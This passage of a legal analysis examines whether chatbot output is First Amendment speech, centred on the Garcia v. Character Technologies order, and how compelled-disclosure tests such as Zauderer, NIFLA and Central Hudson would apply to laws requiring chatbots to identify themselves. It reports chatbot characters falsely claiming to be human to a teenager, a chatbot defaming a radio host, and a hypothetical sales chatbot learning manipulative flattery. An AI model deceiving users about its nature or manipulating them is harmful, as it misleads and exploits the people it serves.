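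Conway's main complaint was that the defendants had not explained their analogies. They compared the characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, and to people on social media. She wanted to know how a chatbot resembles these, and wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". In her view, speech has to be expressive, meaning it must communicate ideas or carry a message, even an unclear one.

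Conway turned to Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, the social media case, for help with that question. Barrett wrote that if people write an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out their own choice to exclude a message, and the First Amendment protects that choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also left open whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a large language model to decide which posts those are. Conway thought that Character.AI's output looked more like the cases Barrett was unsure about.

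The concurrence only weakly supports that conclusion. Barrett was writing about the removal of other people's posts, whereas a chatbot composes new text. More importantly, her question was about speakers, namely whether a platform's owners had expressed anything, while the company's argument was about listeners. In *Lamont* the reader won although Justice Brennan doubted that the foreign senders had any rights. If the same reasoning applies to a chatbot, the lack of a human choice behind each sentence does not defeat the user's claim. Conway could have answered that the *Peking Review* had human authors who meant something by it, but she did not discuss *Lamont*.

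### What the order left standing

Conway did not rule that the outputs are unprotected, though some of Garcia's supporters have read her order that way. The Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on Garcia's case, lists "The outputs are not protected speech" among its takeaways. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* more accurately calls Conway's treatment of the issue a "punt".

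Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, and two of her rulings matter for laws on persuasive AI. She treated Character.AI as a product, but only where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app and not "ideas or expressions within the app". She counted the human mannerisms among the design features. She also held that Garcia had properly alleged deception, partly because characters insisted they were real people and Sewell allegedly believed them. So Florida's general consumer law may apply to a chatbot that claims to be human, even without a special statute on bots. Conway did not discuss how the First Amendment would apply to a rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves even when they don't claim to be human.

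Character Technologies asked for permission to file an immediate appeal, and several groups tried to file briefs in support. Conway turned down four such requests because she found the briefs unhelpful, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). In July 2025 she also denied permission to appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the lawsuit would continue even if the company won on appeal, and that the higher court could not decide the appeal without analysing Garcia's factual allegations. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order, and a trial judge's order does not bind other courts.

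A Georgia state court resolved a defamation suit over a chatbot's output without having to decide whether the First Amendment covers that output. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener’s First Amendment*, explains that the judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 partly because Walters could not show negligence or "actual malice". The First Amendment requires public figures to prove actual malice when they sue for defamation, so the judge treated the output much as she would have treated a newspaper article.

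OpenAI now faces the question in other cases. About a dozen wrongful-death and product-liability suits against it are proceeding together in California. Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* that, in a federal case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has argued that the company can't use the First Amendment as a defense. Some rulings in these cases have addressed only procedure. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge in California let a suit over a murder-suicide go ahead, but the dispute was about whether it should wait for a similar case in state court.

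A ruling on social media comes closer to Barrett's question. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to suspend a California law that requires parental consent before children can use personalised feeds. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, condemns the decision, which by his account protects a website when it blocks speech but not when it recommends it. If other courts follow that approach, a chatbot that adjusts its pitch to each customer could have a weak claim to protection, since it resembles a personalised feed more than a moderator enforcing a policy. However, the California ruling came at a preliminary stage, and a feed, unlike a chatbot, arranges posts written mostly by people.

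### The developer's choices

One argument for coverage is that a chatbot's output expresses the views of the people who made it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), two groups that campaign for civil liberties online, develop this argument in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), filed in support of an immediate appeal in *Garcia*. They begin with ELIZA, an early chatbot whose programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote rules for responding to keywords. ELIZA asked about other family members when a user mentioned "my mother", and about the father when a user mentioned "my father". Weizenbaum could not predict every conversation, but his rules reflected his judgments about what was worth asking.

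Chatbot developers make choices of this kind when they select training data and pay people to label it. They often write a specification of what the model should and should not say. They then hire reviewers to rate its answers against a standard, which could reward plain language or, in the brief's example, criticism of abortion. They can also add standing instructions. CDT and EFF say X's chatbot brought up allegations of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions because programmers had told it to emphasise them. The groups also cite *Turner*, where cable companies had a speech interest in their selection of channels even though they didn't control every programme.

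Corbin Barthold, a lawyer for the technology trade group NetChoice, told a congressional briefing in September 2026 that a developer makes an expressive decision when it sets how readily a chatbot agrees with users or whether it has a sense of humour (NetCaucus, 2026). At the same event, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center agreed that some of the things developers do are expressive, but thought that "a lot of them are not" and that the difficulty was telling them apart.

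The argument is strong when a company has chosen the message. If the insurer tells its chatbot to explain why whole-life policies are a good investment, the pitch is the insurer's own opinion in the chatbot's words. The argument is much weaker if the insurer only tells the chatbot to sell as many policies as possible. The model might then learn to mention one customer's children and flatter another, perhaps without anyone at the company knowing that it does either. In that case the insurer resembles Barrett's owners who leave the decisions to an AI tool. On this theory, a company's claim to protection weakens as it leaves more of the persuasion to the machine.

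### The user's rights

CDT and EFF also point out that users express themselves through chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot for a polite email to a noisy neighbour, or for a draft of a sermon or wedding vows, is using it as a tool, and the result is mainly the user's own expression. FIRE, a free-speech group, makes a similar argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, comparing AI output to expression created with any other tool. This argument protects a citizen who has a chatbot write her campaign leaflet, but it does little for the insurer, whose customer visited the website for a quote and didn't ask to be persuaded to buy.

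The right to receive speech covers more output because it doesn't depend on who composed the text. Barthold told the congressional audience to think of attempts to censor chatbots "first and foremost, as attacks on you", and ranked the right to use tools for speech second and the companies' own rights third. Barthold gave the example of Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights but whom Americans have a right to read. Kate Ruane of CDT agreed that robots have no rights and that the speech interests belong particularly to users.

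Dobson Santiago bases coverage on this right alone, and reports that the legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue for coverage on much the same grounds. Courts would then ask whether the text that reached the user carried meaning, which they can judge by reading it, instead of whether a machine can speak. Dobson Santiago adds that a reader's stake in what she reads stays the same from one model to the next, while a rule based on how sophisticated the machine is would have to be relitigated with each new model.

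One objection is that every precedent involved a human author somewhere, such as Aristotle or the pharmacists in Virginia. But the Court's reasons for protecting recipients mostly apply to machine-written text too. A customer comparing drug prices benefits from an accurate list whether a pharmacist or a program compiled it. It's harder to extend reasons that depend on hearing what somebody else believes, such as Meiklejohn's concern for views that someone responsibly holds.

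A more practical objection is that the right could reach too far. Almost every modern appliance displays words, and if the right covers anything that conveys meaning, a company could challenge a safety rule by describing its product as a source of information. Dobson Santiago takes this danger seriously and cites *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court used reasoning close to a listener-rights argument to strike down a state privacy law on the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions.

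### The case against coverage

Garcia's lawyers argued that speech needs a speaker who intends to say something. They cited *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the flag-burning case, in which the Court asked whether the defendant had meant to convey a particular message. They also cited a 1980s federal appeals court opinion about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners objected to paying for a business licence. The judges wrote that Blackie "cannot be considered a 'person'" and so had no free-speech rights to infringe.

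Neither precedent fits well. The Supreme Court uses the intent test for conduct such as burning a flag, and Conway agreed with the defendants about that. But she reached a similar requirement another way, reasoning that a test for whether conduct is enough like speech presupposes that speech itself is expressive. The company replied to the cat case by arguing that the judges had not considered anyone's right to listen to Blackie. Conway cited that case only in a footnote, where she said that a chatbot is not a person. The company could concede that without giving up its argument.

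A law clinic at the University of Colorado filed a brief against the company on behalf of three youth organisations. Grigic, one of the students who drafted it, summarises its arguments in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*. The brief argues that language models lack human intent and expressive purpose because they generate text by applying statistical methods to training data. It also draws an analogy with copyright, which does not protect works that no human created. But copyright law decides who may own a work, not whether the government may ban it. Anyone may copy Aristotle's writings, for example, but the government still cannot ban them.

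Last, the clinic argued that the judge needed facts before she could rule on the First Amendment, and she decided nearly the same. Facts about how a company builds its chatbot, such as whether employees picked the arguments a sales chatbot uses, could matter a great deal if coverage depends on the developer's choices. They matter less if coverage depends on the user's right to receive speech, which explains why the company's supporters thought a court could rule without waiting for evidence.

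One intermediate position, argued in a Verfassungsblog article (2025), is that the First Amendment may cover some AI output but not all of it. Courts seem most likely to reach this result, because a citizen's AI-drafted leaflet has so little in common with a sales pitch that an AI produces unsupervised.

### What each answer would mean for the two laws

If AI output is not speech, the state needs only a rational reason for regulating it. The ban on insurance pitches would survive, and so would the notice law and almost any limit on how chatbots persuade. But a legislature could also forbid chatbots to criticise the governor, and a user who wanted to know what was wrong with the governor's budget would have no free-speech claim. CDT and EFF give other examples, such as officials making chatbots "teach the controversy" about evolution or preventing them from writing wedding vows for same-sex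 couples. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the think tank TechFreedom, describes the dispute as one about whether the government may use AI to distort people's understanding of the past and the present.

This is a good reason to want some coverage, but it does not show that all chatbot output needs the fullest protection. CDT and EFF themselves say that coverage would neither settle which level of scrutiny applies nor rule out liability. They took no position on whether Garcia should win.

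If output is covered as the developer's or the insurer's own speech, the company can object as a speaker that the ban silences it and that the notice law makes it say something it would rather leave out. But a company that claims the pitch as its own expression will find it harder to disown the pitch when it turns out to be false. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that if the *Garcia* defendants were not claiming to be the publishers either, their First Amendment role was unclear.

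If AI output were protected only through listeners' rights, the ban would still burden the user's right to receive advice, but the notice law would not deprive her of anything. Nobody could raise the usual objection to compelled speech on the chatbot's behalf, because the chatbot has no right to stay silent about what it is.

The insurer is still a company run by people, and the state would be ordering it to display a statement, so it could claim a right of its own not to make that statement even if the rest of the conversation was not its speech. A theory about who owns the output can't defeat that claim, although it does remove the argument that the notice alters a message the insurer composed.

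The other complication is that some users may not want the notice. An adult who enjoys an interactive story might find it ruined by a reminder every few minutes, and could argue that the state has interfered with speech she chose to receive. A single notice at the start would burden her very little. A requirement so costly that companies withdrew their chatbots would burden her a great deal, even if legislators didn't intend that result. The listener's right therefore places some limit on how intrusive disclosure laws can be, but it is not a general objection to telling people the truth.

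A limit on persuasion could pass the same test if users controlled it. For example, a rule could require the insurer's chatbot to stop selling when a user tells it to. A rule that capped persuasiveness for everyone would differ because it would also apply to users who want to hear the best case for buying a policy.

A state might instead try to avoid the First Amendment by regulating design. Dobson Santiago would allow this, on the view that the First Amendment covers ideas and information but not a system's functional design. Rules on age checks fit this distinction easily, but rules on persuasion are harder to classify. A lawnmower without a blade guard is dangerous whatever it communicates, but if someone builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative messages, the defect is in what the chatbot writes. Dobson Santiago concedes that a rule against such a design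 comes close to a rule against the speech. A law against training the insurer's chatbot to maximise sales raises the same problem, since a court might see it as restricting either a manufacturing process or effective argument.

### Who uses the listener argument

The listener argument could help a state defend a bot notice, but companies and their allies now use it mostly to oppose regulation. In *Garcia*, a chatbot company used it to try to get a lawsuit over a user's death dismissed. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress backed the company's appeal, arguing that uncertainty about the First Amendment could deter investment in AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised Conway's ruling. In *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), Barthold argues that protecting AI output is clearly better than letting the government decide what AI may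 produce.

Some of these writers are sincerely worried about censorship, and CDT and EFF are campaign groups with a long record of defending users. But the argument reached the Florida court in a peculiar way. Sewell was a Character.AI user. When his mother sued on behalf of his estate, the company invoked the rights of its other users in its defense, though none of them had joined the case.

Conway did not ask whether the company and its users wanted the same thing. In the beer case they clearly did, since the vendor wanted to sell and the young men wanted to buy. Companies and users may often agree in opposing a ban on chatbots too. They are much less likely to agree about a notice law, because the insurer may prefer that customers not think about whether they are talking to a machine, while the customers may want to know. A court could reasonably refuse to let the insurer assert its customers'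 rights in that case.

Users who object to a law can also sue for themselves, as Lamont did. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court required listeners to show a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker", and CDT and EFF argue that anyone who has chosen to question a chatbot has such a connection. If a notice law deprived people of speech they valued, some of them could tell the court themselves, and a judge would not have to rely on the company's account of what its customers want.

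## The tests courts apply when the law forces a disclosure

A company that must display a notice can object that the state is forcing it to speak. A judge decides whether the objection succeeds by working through a series of questions, and a notice about mobile phones in Berkeley, California, illustrates each one.

In 2015 the city ordered shops to give the notice to everyone who bought or leased a phone. The notice said that phones must meet federal guidelines on exposure to radio-frequency radiation. It warned that people who carry a switched-on phone in a pocket or a bra "may exceed the federal guidelines", and referred them to the phone's manual for instructions on safe use. A shop could put up one poster or hand out a leaflet, and could add its own comments. CTIA, a trade association for the wireless industry, sued. In *CTIA* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that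 covers California, refused by two votes to one to suspend the ordinance.

| Question | Wording from the opinions | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the forced statement commercial speech? | "the proposal of a commercial transaction" | Usually strict scrutiny; exacting scrutiny for election disclosures |
| Is it factual and uncontroversial? | "purely factual and uncontroversial information" | The *Zauderer* test does not apply, and many courts turn to *Central Hudson* |
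| Does it serve the state's purpose? | "reasonably related" to the state's interest | The law fails |
| Is the burden acceptable? | Not "unjustified or unduly burdensome" | The law fails |
| If *Zauderer* does not apply, does the law pass *Central Hudson*? | It must "directly advance" a substantial interest and not be "more extensive than is necessary" | The law fails |

Sokhansanj and Arnold observe in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that most disclosure laws survive once a court decides that *Zauderer* applies, so the outcome depends largely on the first two questions.

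### Whether the statement is commercial speech

North Carolina once required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of the money they had collected over the past year had gone to the charities. Donors would presumably have wanted to know this, but the Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). The Court declined to separate the fundraisers' paid requests for money from their advocacy for a cause, so it gave the whole appeal the protection of non-commercial speech.

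The rule changed the content of the fundraisers' speech, and North Carolina could have published the figures itself. The Court wrote that the First Amendment "does not permit the State to sacrifice speech for efficiency". So outside commerce, a state cannot justify a forced disclosure merely by showing that the audience would find it useful. But Justice Brennan added in a footnote that a state may require fundraisers to disclose that they are professionals. Donors then learn who is talking to them, and the fundraiser does not have to volunteer a damaging statistic.

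In Berkeley's case, both sides agreed that the ordinance regulated commercial speech. If the city had instead ordered a consumer group to print the warning in a pamphlet about phones, the city would have faced strict scrutiny and probably lost, because it could have printed the warning itself. The line between commercial and noncommercial speech isn't always so clear. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit held that reports California demanded from social media companies were not commercial speech, even though the companies are businesses.

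### Disclosure in elections

Political advertising is not commercial speech either, but courts apply a less strict test to election disclosure laws than they did to the rule in *Riley*. Citizens United, a conservative non-profit, made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to advertise it on television. Federal law required such advertisements to state who was responsible for them, and required anyone who spent more than $10,000 a year on certain election broadcasts to report the spending.

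In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld related disclosure duties by eight votes to one. It applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a "substantial relation" between the disclosure and a "sufficiently important" government interest. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that disclosure does not stop anyone from speaking and that it helps voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". That listener interest helped the government defend the duties, even though political speech normally receives the strongest protection.

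Exacting scrutiny is still a demanding test. California used to require charities to give its attorney general the names of their main donors. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court held that a state must also tailor such a demand narrowly to its purpose, and struck down California's rule because officials hardly used the lists. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court protected anonymous political leaflets. *Riley* also used the phrase "exacting First Amendment scrutiny," but meant what courts now call strict scrutiny.

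The judges would have applied exacting scrutiny if Berkeley had required phone companies to disclose that they were paying for advertisements against a local ballot measure, but the city's notice had nothing to do with an election.

### Why a seller has little right to stay silent

The lenient test for commercial disclosures comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised in newspapers for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. His advertisement said that clients who recovered nothing would owe "no legal fees". Ohio reprimanded him, partly because he had not mentioned that clients who lost might still have to pay court costs.

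The Court upheld that part of the reprimand. Justice White, who had also written *Red Lion*, explained that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because of "the value to consumers of the information such speech provides". Zauderer's interest in leaving out a fact about his services was therefore "minimal". Ohio only had to show that its rule was reasonably related to preventing deception. It did not need a survey, because many people obviously don't know that lawyers distinguish "fees" from "costs". It also did not have to prove that its rule was the least restrictive one that would work.

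In disclosure cases, a listener-centred theory helps a state regulate a speaker, which it mostly does not do in cases on the right to receive speech. If the law protects an advertisement because readers benefit from it, the advertiser has little basis for using that protection to keep useful facts from them. A speaker-centred theory could reach this result only by giving commercial speakers less protection from the start, as Baker and Shiffrin do.

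But the reasoning didn't allow Ohio to remove anything from the advertisement. Ohio also banned drawings in lawyers' advertisements, arguing that pictures can affect people subconsciously and that officials would struggle to prove which ones were manipulative. The Court demanded evidence and found none. Ohio could make Zauderer add a sentence about costs, but it could not make him remove the drawing of the Dalkon Shield, because the drawing was accurate. A state defending the ban on insurance pitches would have the same problem if it only asserted that chatbots manipulate people.

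Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought the majority "greatly overstates" the difference between forcing speech and suppressing it. He wanted states to show that an advertisement was inherently likely to deceive or had deceived people, and that the disclosure directly remedied the problem. He also objected that Ohio had never clearly told lawyers what they had to disclose.

In *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), the Court applied the *Zauderer* test to a federal law that required law firms that help people with bankruptcy to identify themselves in advertisements as debt relief agencies and to mention bankruptcy. A firm objected that the label would confuse the public. The Court upheld the requirement because an advertisement that promises debt relief without mentioning bankruptcy can mislead people, and because firms could still add their own explanations.

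### How *NIFLA* narrowed the test

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) made the lenient test harder to use. California had passed a law about crisis pregnancy centres, which offer free services to pregnant women and try to dissuade them from having abortions. Licensed centres had to tell clients that the state offered free or cheap contraception, prenatal care and abortions, and give them a telephone number. Unlicensed centres had to say that they had no licence and no licensed medical provider. The Court ruled against both notices by five votes to four.

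Justice Clarence Thomas held that *Zauderer* did not cover the licensed notice because it described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and one of those services was abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". He left open whether strict scrutiny applied, because the notice failed even intermediate scrutiny. California said it wanted to inform low-income women, but it had exempted most of the nearly 1,000 community clinics that could have informed them. It could also have run its own advertising campaign.

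The licensed notice was true, and some clients would have been glad to have it. Under *Zauderer*'s reasoning, those facts should have counted heavily against a speaker's slight interest in withholding the information. Thomas instead stressed that the centres were devoted to opposing abortion. Fowler's *The “Uncontroversial” Controversy in Compelled Commercial Disclosures* criticises the ruling for ignoring the listeners' interests on which *Zauderer* was based.

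The ruling has a reasonable defence. The centres were promoting a belief rather than selling something, so they had more in common with the fundraisers in *Riley* than with a lawyer looking for clients. If Thomas had relied on that distinction alone, the case would matter much less to ordinary businesses. But he also relied on the word "uncontroversial", so any company that dislikes a required disclosure can argue that it is controversial.

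The unlicensed notice was more like a bot notice, because it told a woman what kind of organisation she was dealing with. The Court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied to it, because the notice would fail even if it did. A state has to prove that the harm it wants to prevent is "potentially real not purely hypothetical". California had offered no evidence that women mistook the centres' staff for licensed professionals, and at oral argument its lawyer denied that the law was based on women not realising what the centres were. Thomas noted that the state might still gather such evidence later in the case.

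California also required too much of the centres. They had to post the notice on site in large type and include it in every advertisement, in as many as 13 languages in some counties. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* repeats the Court's example of a "Choose Life" billboard, on which the required notices would have drowned out the centre's own message.

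The Ninth Circuit upheld Berkeley's notice in 2017, but the Supreme Court ordered it to reconsider in light of *NIFLA*. Berkeley had prepared better than California, with a survey in which most people did not know that federal tests assume a small gap between a phone and the body. Its notice also took up only one poster or leaflet. San Francisco had required warnings about sugary drinks to fill at least a fifth of certain advertisements, and the Ninth Circuit found that unduly burdensome a few months before it ruled on Berkeley's notice again. If Berkeley had demanded that much space in phone advertisements, its notice would probably have failed too, even if every word was true.

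### When a fact is misleading or controversial

The Ninth Circuit's judges disagreed about whether Berkeley's notice was "purely factual". The majority checked it sentence by sentence and found each one literally true. Judge Michelle Friedland dissented. Because the notice began and ended with safety, she thought customers would take it to mean that carrying a phone in a pocket was unsafe, which the city had not tried to prove. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had set its exposure limits about 50 times below the level at which researchers had seen harm in laboratory animals.

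Friedland would have blocked the ordinance, reasoning that a state may not make businesses mislead customers about their own products. Her approach fits *Zauderer*'s reasoning better than the majority's does. If disclosure is valuable because it informs consumers, courts should judge it by what consumers come to believe, and a set of true sentences can leave them with a false belief. The majority did have some support in the facts, since the FCC already made manufacturers put similar information in their manuals, shops could explain the notice in their own words, and CTIA had no evidence about how customers understood it.

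The requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" has become harder to interpret. Stenz (2019), in *The Demise of Zauderer*, explains that some courts used to ask only whether a disclosure was true, but that *NIFLA* allowed even an indisputable fact to fall outside the test. In Berkeley's case, the Ninth Circuit read *NIFLA* narrowly, reasoning that a fact is not controversial simply because somebody can connect it to a controversial subject. California's notice in *NIFLA* had taken sides in a "heated political controversy" and made the centres deliver a message at odds with their mission. Although people disagree about whether phone radiation is dangerous, a shop that hands out a safety leaflet is not taking a political side.

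Later rulings have departed from that reading. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have rejected required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagree about the risk. Berkeley's notice might have failed under that approach, since CTIA insisted that phones pose no danger.

In a Fifth Circuit case against Texas, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which litigates on behalf of business interests, goes further and argues that a government script is controversial when it "seeks to countermand a proposed commercial transaction". That standard would leave very little of the *Zauderer* test, because a safety warning often matters most when it persuades somebody not to buy. It is also hard to reconcile with *NIFLA*, where the Court said it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible".

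Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may, without saying so, be warier of disclosures that portray a product as harmful than of those that simply tell users how it works. If so, a notice saying that an adviser is software has a better chance of being upheld than one saying that the software gives dangerous advice.

### Whether the lenient test reaches beyond deception

White wrote that a disclosure must be reasonably related to "preventing deception of consumers". Berkeley wanted to protect people's health and did not accuse phone shops of deceiving anybody, so the Ninth Circuit had to decide whether *Zauderer* applied when there was no deception to prevent.

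The leading case for a broad reading is *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014), in which the full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered country-of-origin labels on meat. Meat sold without such labels was not necessarily deceptive. The court reasoned that the justices had described the test in terms of deception because *Zauderer* and *Milavetz* both concerned misleading advertisements. But the justices' reason for the test, that consumers benefit from information, "sweeps far more broadly", the court said. The Ninth Circuit agreed, and observed that every other federal appeals court to decide the question had done the same. One of them had upheld a Vermont law requiring labels on products that contain mercury.

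These courts do not let a state demand every fact that consumers might like to know. The Ninth Circuit requires a "substantial" interest, but defines that as "more than trivial". In a 1996 case about Vermont's labels for milk from hormone-treated cows, the appeals court in New York held that consumers' curiosity was not a strong enough reason. A state might meet the same objection if it defended bot notices only on the ground that people want to know whether they are talking to a machine. It would have a stronger case if it showed that knowing this affects how people judge what they hear.

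The argument for reading *Zauderer* narrowly starts from the words of its holding. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) argues that the Court let governments compel speech so easily when fraud was the concern because they have always had the power to fight fraud. It sees no reason for leniency without that concern, and it quotes Judge Janice Rogers Brown's dissent in *American Meat Institute*. Friedland wrote in her *Berkeley* dissent that, if she were free to decide, she would confine *Zauderer* to false or misleading advertisements.

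Justice Thomas would go further. He was willing to re-examine *Zauderer* when the Court decided *Milavetz* in 2010, and in 2024 he wrote that the Court "should reconsider" it, according to AEI's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024). AEI says he is mainly concerned that the test gives too little weight to First Amendment interests. This objection challenges the test's listener-centred premise, because if a business has a serious interest of its own in not speaking, the usefulness of the information to customers cannot make that interest minimal.

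The Supreme Court has not resolved the dispute. The Ninth Circuit took *NIFLA*'s sentence about health and safety warnings as a sign that the justices accept the broad reading. But the sentence is weak evidence for that, because the Court declined to question such warnings without identifying which test they pass.

The dispute matters less when customers regularly mistake the insurer's chatbot for a human agent, because the notice law then prevents deception and can qualify for the lenient test on either reading. If the chatbot has a robot's face and nobody makes that mistake, the state needs the broad reading or must defend the law under a stricter test.

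### What happens when *Zauderer* does not apply

Many courts then turn to *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York had banned an electric utility from promoting electricity use. The Supreme Court accepted that the state had a substantial interest in saving energy and that the ban advanced it. But the ban also stopped the utility from advertising equipment that could have saved energy, so it restricted more speech than necessary. In 1989 the Court clarified that the test requires a reasonable fit between a law and its purpose, not the least restrictive law imaginable.

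Berkeley would have had a harder time under this test. Protecting health is a substantial interest, and a single poster leaves shops free to say whatever else they like, but the city would also have had to show that its notice directly advanced that interest. It would probably have failed to show this, because the Ninth Circuit conceded that nothing in the record proved phone radiation dangerous, and the FCC had said that exceeding its limits did not necessarily make a phone unsafe. The choice of test therefore mattered more to Berkeley than the wording of the notice.

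In 2020 a trial judge, Edward Chen, struck down the ordinance because federal law overrode it, not on First Amendment grounds. Courthouse News reports that he relied partly on a 2019 FCC finding that even exposure above the limits would be well below dangerous levels. According to Wireless Estimator's *After five-year legal battle, Berkeley must end extra radiation warning requirement*, he wrote that the FCC could properly conclude that the ordinance "overwarns". This resembles Friedland's complaint.

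Courts disagree about how the *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson* tests relate. Some apply *Zauderer* to forced disclosures and *Central Hudson* to restrictions. Others treat *Zauderer* as an exception to *Central Hudson*, or apply *Central Hudson*, the stricter test, first and leave the dispute unresolved if the law survives. In *xAI v. Bonta*, for instance, the trial judge applied *Central Hudson* to a California law on AI training data.

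The Supreme Court may soon take up part of this disagreement. Oregon makes drug companies explain in writing why they raised certain prices, and it can publish the explanations. According to PYMNTS, a trial judge struck the law down, partly because the state had not shown how it would lower drug costs. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in August 2025. Oregon's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) says the appeals court used *Central Hudson* and merely applied settled law.

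The drug industry's trade association has asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether courts should uphold a reporting duty whenever it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026). In June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its views. In *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, Morgan (2026), who opposes Oregon's law, cites an estimate that the Court goes on to hear 70 to 75 per cent of the cases in which it makes this request.

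A state relies on a listener interest when it tries to correct an information asymmetry, in which a seller knows something the buyer doesn't. The AI company xAI filed a brief supporting the drug companies and, by Morgan's account, warned that if Oregon wins, governments could demand any information they think consumers might find interesting. The insurer's chatbot also creates an asymmetry, because the insurer knows the agent is software and the customer may not. A broad ruling against Oregon could therefore weaken bot notices, especially where a state cannot show that anyone was deceived.

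## Rulings on technology disclosure laws, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, companies, trade groups and a maker of political parodies went to court over state laws that required them to publish reports, labels or warnings. The rulings below are the best evidence of how judges would approach a law requiring a bot notice, though none decides whether a state can require one. The last ruling in the table is about greenhouse gases, but it matters here because the Ninth Circuit issued it nine days before hearing a case about AI training data. "Blocked" means a judge stopped the state from enforcing the requirement while the lawsuit continued.

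| Case | What had to be disclosed | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) | How a platform defines and moderates hate speech, misinformation and similar posts | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) | The risks an online service poses to children | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) | That an election parody is manipulated | Strict scrutiny | Mostly blocked |
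| *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025) | That an algorithm set a price using the customer's personal data | *Zauderer* | Suit dismissed |
| *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025) | How social media affects children's health | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) | A summary of the data used to train an AI system | *Central Hudson* | In force during appeal |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026) | A company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys | Intermediate scrutiny | In force |
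| The same case | Emissions elsewhere in its supply chain, and its climate-related financial risks | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |

### Reports on moderation and on risks to children

A 2022 California law made large social media companies report to the state's attorney general twice a year. A company had to say whether its terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation, harassment and two other categories, and supply any definitions. It also had to describe its policies on each category and count the posts it had flagged and acted on. A company that left something out could be fined up to $15,000 per violation per day. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, counted at least 161 separate disclosures in the original version of the law.

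X Corp., which owns the platform X, sued. The trial judge upheld the reporting requirement under *Zauderer*, reasoning that companies only had to state policies they already had, and that this would help people decide where to get and share news. The Ninth Circuit reversed in September 2024. In the opinion, reprinted on FindLaw as *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the judges acknowledged that their court had sometimes treated speech as commercial even when it did not propose a sale, as with contract negotiations and Berkeley's phone notice, both of which told people about the terms of a transaction. But the judges thought the moderation reports would also "express a view about those terms", because the reports would reveal whether the company believed a category of speech should be defined and prohibited.

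Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the judges seemed willing to let a state require a platform to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies. X had not appealed against the duty to post its terms, so that duty stayed in force. But California could not make X say how its rules dealt with "misinformation", because the answer would place X on one side of a political argument.

The reports then failed strict scrutiny because California could have required less. For instance, it could have required a company to say whether it moderated a category of speech, without making the company define that category. Goldman, who welcomed the result, doubts that this alternative would be constitutional either.

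Goldman also criticises the court's reasons for calling the reports non-commercial, one of which was that a social media company has no economic motivation to say what they contain. But customers may use any disclosure to decide whether to do business with a company, so any disclosure can affect its income. Goldman thinks the real problem was that the reports would push platforms to change what they publish. That explanation is more convincing, because courts regularly treat a company's warnings about its own product as commercial speech, even though hardly any company has an economic motive to publish them.

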